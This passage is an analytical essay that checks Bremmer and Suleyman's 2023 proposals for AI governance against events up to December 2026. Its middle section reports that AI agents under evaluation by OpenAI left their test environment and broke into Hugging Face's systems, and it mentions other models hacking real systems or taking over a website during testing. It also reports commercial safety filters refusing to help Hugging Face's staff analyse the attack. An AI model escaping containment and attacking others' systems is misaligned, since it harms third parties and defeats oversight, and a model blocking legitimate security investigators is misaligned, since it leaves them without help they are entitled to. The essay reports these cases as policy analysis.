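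The G20 is a sensible place to try this because it includes both the United States and China and created the FSB. The third guardrail would also make independent checks an international norm. But the outline covers developers without mentioning what governments build for themselves, and it leaves open whether companies would sign. Burnham's statement that "elected governments" must shape AI's future suggests a smaller role for companies than Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind.

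China may also doubt that a close American ally can be neutral. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, with very little time to reconcile them. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which would be easier to assemble but would lack the universal membership that Bremmer and Suleyman thought essential.

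### Who can act in an emergency?

The Geotechnology Stability Board was meant to coordinate the response to AI crises and have dangerous open-weight models taken down. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission part of this takedown power. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that does not comply. Developers of the most capable open-weight models are not exempt. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, measures for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the act, can also include withdrawal and limits on distribution.

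These powers apply only in the European market and target the company that made the model, so existing copies remain a problem, as they would for the essay's board. Experts told Axios last July that open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's best systems within months. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs said that developers can add protections to the models they host, but "the copies already downloaded never will" have them. A takedown order is therefore most useful in the first hours, and a body that has to consult several governments is unlikely to act that quickly.

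The incident behind that article is the best test so far of who does what in an AI emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face is the main public host of open-weight models, so it would receive many of a board's takedown orders.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI monitoring, shut the intruder out, reported the breach to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It knew by then that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that providers' safety filters blocked the company's staff from analysing the attack with leading commercial models, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2,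 an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The essay treats open-weight models almost entirely as a danger, but in this case one helped the defenders investigate an attack.

OpenAI learned of its own part later. According to its technical report, as described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It told the public the next day. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its role on 16 July, when it read Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the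 activity "internally". On either chronology, that discovery came after Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI.

The two companies then handled the response themselves. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told other affected services, and shut down and encrypted the research model mainly involved. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR called this "an excellent precedent", and it is hard to think of a better example of outsiders getting direct access to core technology. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. Neither company's first account mentions a public authority directing the work. The UN panel's brief followed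 in September and assessed what had happened.

The crisis board proposed in the essay could not have stopped the attack while it was under way, because OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. From 16 July, a board in direct contact with every large developer might have saved a few days by asking each of them whether it was running tests that fitted Hugging Face's description. Finding the problem earlier would have required someone monitoring inside OpenAI, which later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The essay's call for auditors therefore looks more useful here than its call for a crisis board, provided the auditors examine how a company contains its models as well as what the models can do. The British institute had tested one of the two models OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations.

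OpenAI also decided for itself what to do next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by late August the company had paused some work on new models and delayed the release of one called Astra. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The public relies largely on companies to disclose such cases. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended AI behaviour, according to PYMNTS. Brookings explains that California now requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain those reports through records requests, and the state will not publish its first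 overview until 2027. The OECD runs an international monitor of AI incidents, and the European Commission wants its own reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with it. The monitor could help countries compare incidents, but it does not manage the response to them.

European law has a different gap. A developer's duties to manage and report the gravest risks begin once it places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible for the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points this out while covering another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Outside researchers discovered that takeover, and OpenAI reported it to the Commission. The July breach supports the essay's case for overseeing the whole supply chain, because the harm came before any release.

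## Have the essay's predictions about power and technology come true?

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted new institutions because they expected AI to improve and spread faster than governments could react. They gave rough dates for some of these predictions, and three years is long enough to start checking them.

| Forecast in August 2023 | Due | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with "tens of trillions of parameters" in "the next couple of years" | About August 2025 | Known models have a few trillion | Failed |
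| Models with over 100 trillion parameters "viable within five years" | August 2028 | About 36 times the size of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model | Not yet due, but unlikely |
| Open versions "just two or three years after" the leaders | From about 2025 | Estimates of the lag run from four to eighteen months | Failed, because it took less time |
| Systems with "self-improving capabilities", "soon" | No date | Depends on what counts | Too vague |
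| The EU's AI Act to "apply in full only beginning in 2026" | 2026 | Parts of the act still do not apply | Failed, because it is taking longer |

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of its size. When the essay came out, people thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had over a trillion. In July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion, and its rival Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion. The leading American developers mostly keep the size of their best models secret. Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, guessed that the largest of them around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had "multiple trillions". One of these companies could have a model ten times bigger, but nobody has shown that one does.

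Models have grown slowly partly because running one requires enough fast memory to hold all of it. Nesov expects Nvidia's systems to be behind until 2028 or 2029 for models with tens of trillions of parameters. A laboratory demonstration of a 100-trillion-parameter model might count as "viable", but a commercial product of that size by August 2028 looks unlikely.

Open-weight models caught up much sooner than Bremmer and Suleyman expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. *What comes next with open models*,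 published in the newsletter Interconnects, puts the lag at six to eighteen months. According to SemiAnalysis, open models took sixteen months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024, but only seven to match GPT-4o.

This error strengthens the essay's argument, because faster copying leaves governments less time to act. But Bremmer and Suleyman treated China as the one place where the state might keep control of AI, and openly released models as beyond any state's control. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek make some of the strongest open-weight models, so some of the spread that Bremmer and Suleyman feared comes from companies whose government could probably stop it.

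The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the law as adopted in 2024 left the rules for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices until 2027. Bremmer and Suleyman were right that models would have advanced by then. Their phrase "beyond recognition" is hard to measure, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year on the group's capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning had gained six points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart, a gain the frontier now makes in roughly seven months.

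The prediction about self-improvement can't be scored because Bremmer and Suleyman do not define the term. Developers already use models to help write code for the next model, which is self-improvement in a loose sense. A few weeks after the essay, Suleyman described a stricter sense on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which models update their own code, retrain themselves and produce new weights. He thought any runaway version of this was about a decade away. By December, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote only that AI "may become the first technology with the means to improve on itself".

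### Did computing power grow tenfold a year?

As evidence of AI's speed, Bremmer and Suleyman cited tenfold yearly growth in training compute, for a total increase of about five billion times over ten years. The two figures roughly agree, since tenfold growth for ten years would give ten billion, and five billion works out to 9.3-fold a year.

The essay's figures for growth in training compute do not agree with the best data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and about fivefold a year, with a range of four to six, for frontier language models since 2020. Over ten years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about one million, and fivefold growth by about ten million.

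According to Epoch AI's list of models, GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The largest 2013 model on the list took 2.6 × 10¹⁸. Training computation therefore grew by a factor of about eight million, or 4.9-fold a year. That is close to the fivefold annual rate, but the essay's figure for the total increase is about 600 times too high.

The five billion figure probably came from a different starting point. In 2013 DeepMind, which Suleyman had co-founded, published DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. GPT-4 used about 7.5 billion times as much computing power as DQN. But DQN used only about one nine-hundredth of the compute of that year's largest model, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth at the frontier.

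The essay's main point about speed holds despite the mistake, since Moore's Law would have given only a 32-fold increase over the decade, far less than eight million. The mistake matters more for forecasting. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours in September 2023 that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. That would require tenfold growth a year, whereas fivefold growth would make them 125 times larger. He added that Inflection alone would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. By Epoch AI's estimates, the model Inflection released that November used about half as much compute as GPT-4, and its successor the following March used even less.

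Suleyman later gave a figure closer to Epoch AI's. He wrote on X that training compute for frontier models had grown a trillionfold since 2010, which comes to about sixfold a year.

### Who has steered AI since 2023?

The essay's central prediction, a political one, was that a handful of private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

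Companies have kept most of the money and knowledge in AI. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public funding drove the discoveries. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the private one covers more than research. Spending has grown a great deal since then, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Segal also thinks the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared.

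Suleyman still thought Washington had some power, though. About two weeks after the essay appeared, he told the Financial Times that Nvidia's chips were "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the United States could impose itself on everyone else in AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted Washington to make every buyer of those chips accept at least the voluntary safety pledges made in July. If Washington could do this, it could steer the industry if it chose to.

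In 2026 the US government began to use its power over individual companies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, a supply chain risk after the two fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. At the same time, American forces were relying on Anthropic's model, Claude, to support operations in Iran.

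On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called it his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

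Developers can also decline to take part. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the government defines covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

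Ten days later, however, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Stratfor's *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, and the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers.

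The controls lasted about three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The department wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had therefore needed a licence in the same month that the president declined, in his order, to create a licensing system. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

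It is debatable whether this counts as governing AI. Governing usually means setting rules that companies can read in advance and follow, and that also bind the government. The government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so other developers could not learn from it what would bring the same treatment. The directive applied to one company, and it began and ended abruptly. A secret order is far from the standing rules and inspections that Bremmer and Suleyman had asked for.

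Still, the order changed what a leading company offered to the public, and every other American developer now knows that the government can do this. That is enough to make "regardless" wrong about the US government. Bremmer and Suleyman could fairly reply that their prediction covered only "the next few years", of which nearly three had passed by June 2026, and that the government interrupted access to two models without deciding what Anthropic should build next. But a company that may lose its newest product overnight has to consider the government when it plans the next one.

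The prediction has held up better for the European Union, whose main powers over frontier models began only in August 2026. The US Congress has also not replaced sudden orders with a settled system. None of the bills to regulate frontier AI that were before it in December 2026 has become law.

### States, companies or both

The June controls are consistent with what Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argued in a November 2021 Foreign Policy article answering Bremmer's original argument about technopolarity. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his case. Walt argued that companies depend on rules that governments make and enforce, including the legal privileges that protect them from lawsuits, and that only states can legitimately use force. He also noted that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not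 get chips because a government had decided to block the sales.

Anthropic's experience closely resembles Huawei's. Walt's prediction that people would turn to the government in an emergency, rather than to the heads of technology companies, was less convincing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after the export controls, the two companies ran most of the response themselves.

The same page carries a comment from Alex Pentland of MIT, who called the choice between states and technology companies "a false dichotomy". By 2025 Bremmer had reached a similar view. In 2021 he had described three possible futures, in which companies broke free of states, states reasserted control, or companies replaced states. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none had fully come about, and that the world was instead splitting between a "technopolar" United States, where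 technology companies shape national policy, and a China where the state controls its companies completely.

He kept much of the 2023 argument, including its claims that governments understand little about AI and that rules quickly go out of date. His main new example of corporate power came from the war in Ukraine. Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online in 2022, but Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

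The relationship between companies and the American state has changed since 2023, when "The AI Power Paradox" predicted that the AI revolution would "take place outside government". By 2025 Bremmer thought that AI, aerospace and other frontier technologies needed state backing to grow, which gave their owners a reason to capture the state. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress, then took charge of a programme to cut the federal government while still running his companies. Bremmer called this "a leveraged buyout". His main question had shifted from whether companies would rival states to whether open societies could survive the fusion of the two.

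This revision creates a problem for the 2023 proposals, which relied on a government veto to restrain companies. In 2025 Bremmer described technology moguls who could "write (or erase) their own rules", and a veto would do little to restrain moguls with that much influence. The 2025 essay does not return to the three institutions, and it describes the remaining efforts at global technology governance as "under siege".

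Bremmer acknowledged that the alliance between Trump and the technology industry might not last. Musk left the government within weeks and quarrelled publicly with the president, and a year later the administration was forcing restrictions on Anthropic. So the fusion Bremmer described exists in some cases, but is less one-sided than he feared. Some companies gain from being close to Washington, but this also gives Washington ways to hurt them.

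Segal is more cautious than Walt or Bremmer. He takes the Pentagon dispute as evidence that there is no predictable balance between AI firms and the American state, and leaves open which of them should govern the technology. He also warns that other countries may stop trusting American AI if the government oversteps or politicises the relationship. The June order gave them some reason for distrust, since foreign customers lost two leading models because of a document they could not read. Segal's caution seems right about who holds power now. American companies decide what to build, and the US government can stop them from selling it, but neither has much say over how the other will use its power.

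### Suleyman at Microsoft

Bremmer named Microsoft as one of the "national champions" that prosper through close ties to the US government. Suleyman has run Microsoft's AI division since March 2024, and his aims have changed. In September 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence". By December 2025, in a Bloomberg interview reproduced by Movistar Plus+ (2025), he was promoting "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, he writes that Microsoft is now pushing the frontier with its own chips and that computing power will keep growing.

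In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

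Suleyman knows how hard it is for a company to submit to outside oversight. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of his efforts to bring in outsiders. He told 80,000 Hours that while at DeepMind he spent two years helping to set up an ethics board for Google. The board had nine independent members and no legal power to block a technology. It collapsed within about a week of its launch, after a dispute over one member's views.

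The draft code addresses a danger that Suleyman and Bremmer raised in 2023, that AI might escape human control. But it binds only Microsoft, while the institutions they proposed were supposed to cover every major developer. A company's own code would not have satisfied Suleyman in 2023, when he and Bremmer called voluntary pledges "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". It is unclear whether he still argues for the proposed institutions, since his later statements mostly concern what Microsoft should build and how its models should behave.
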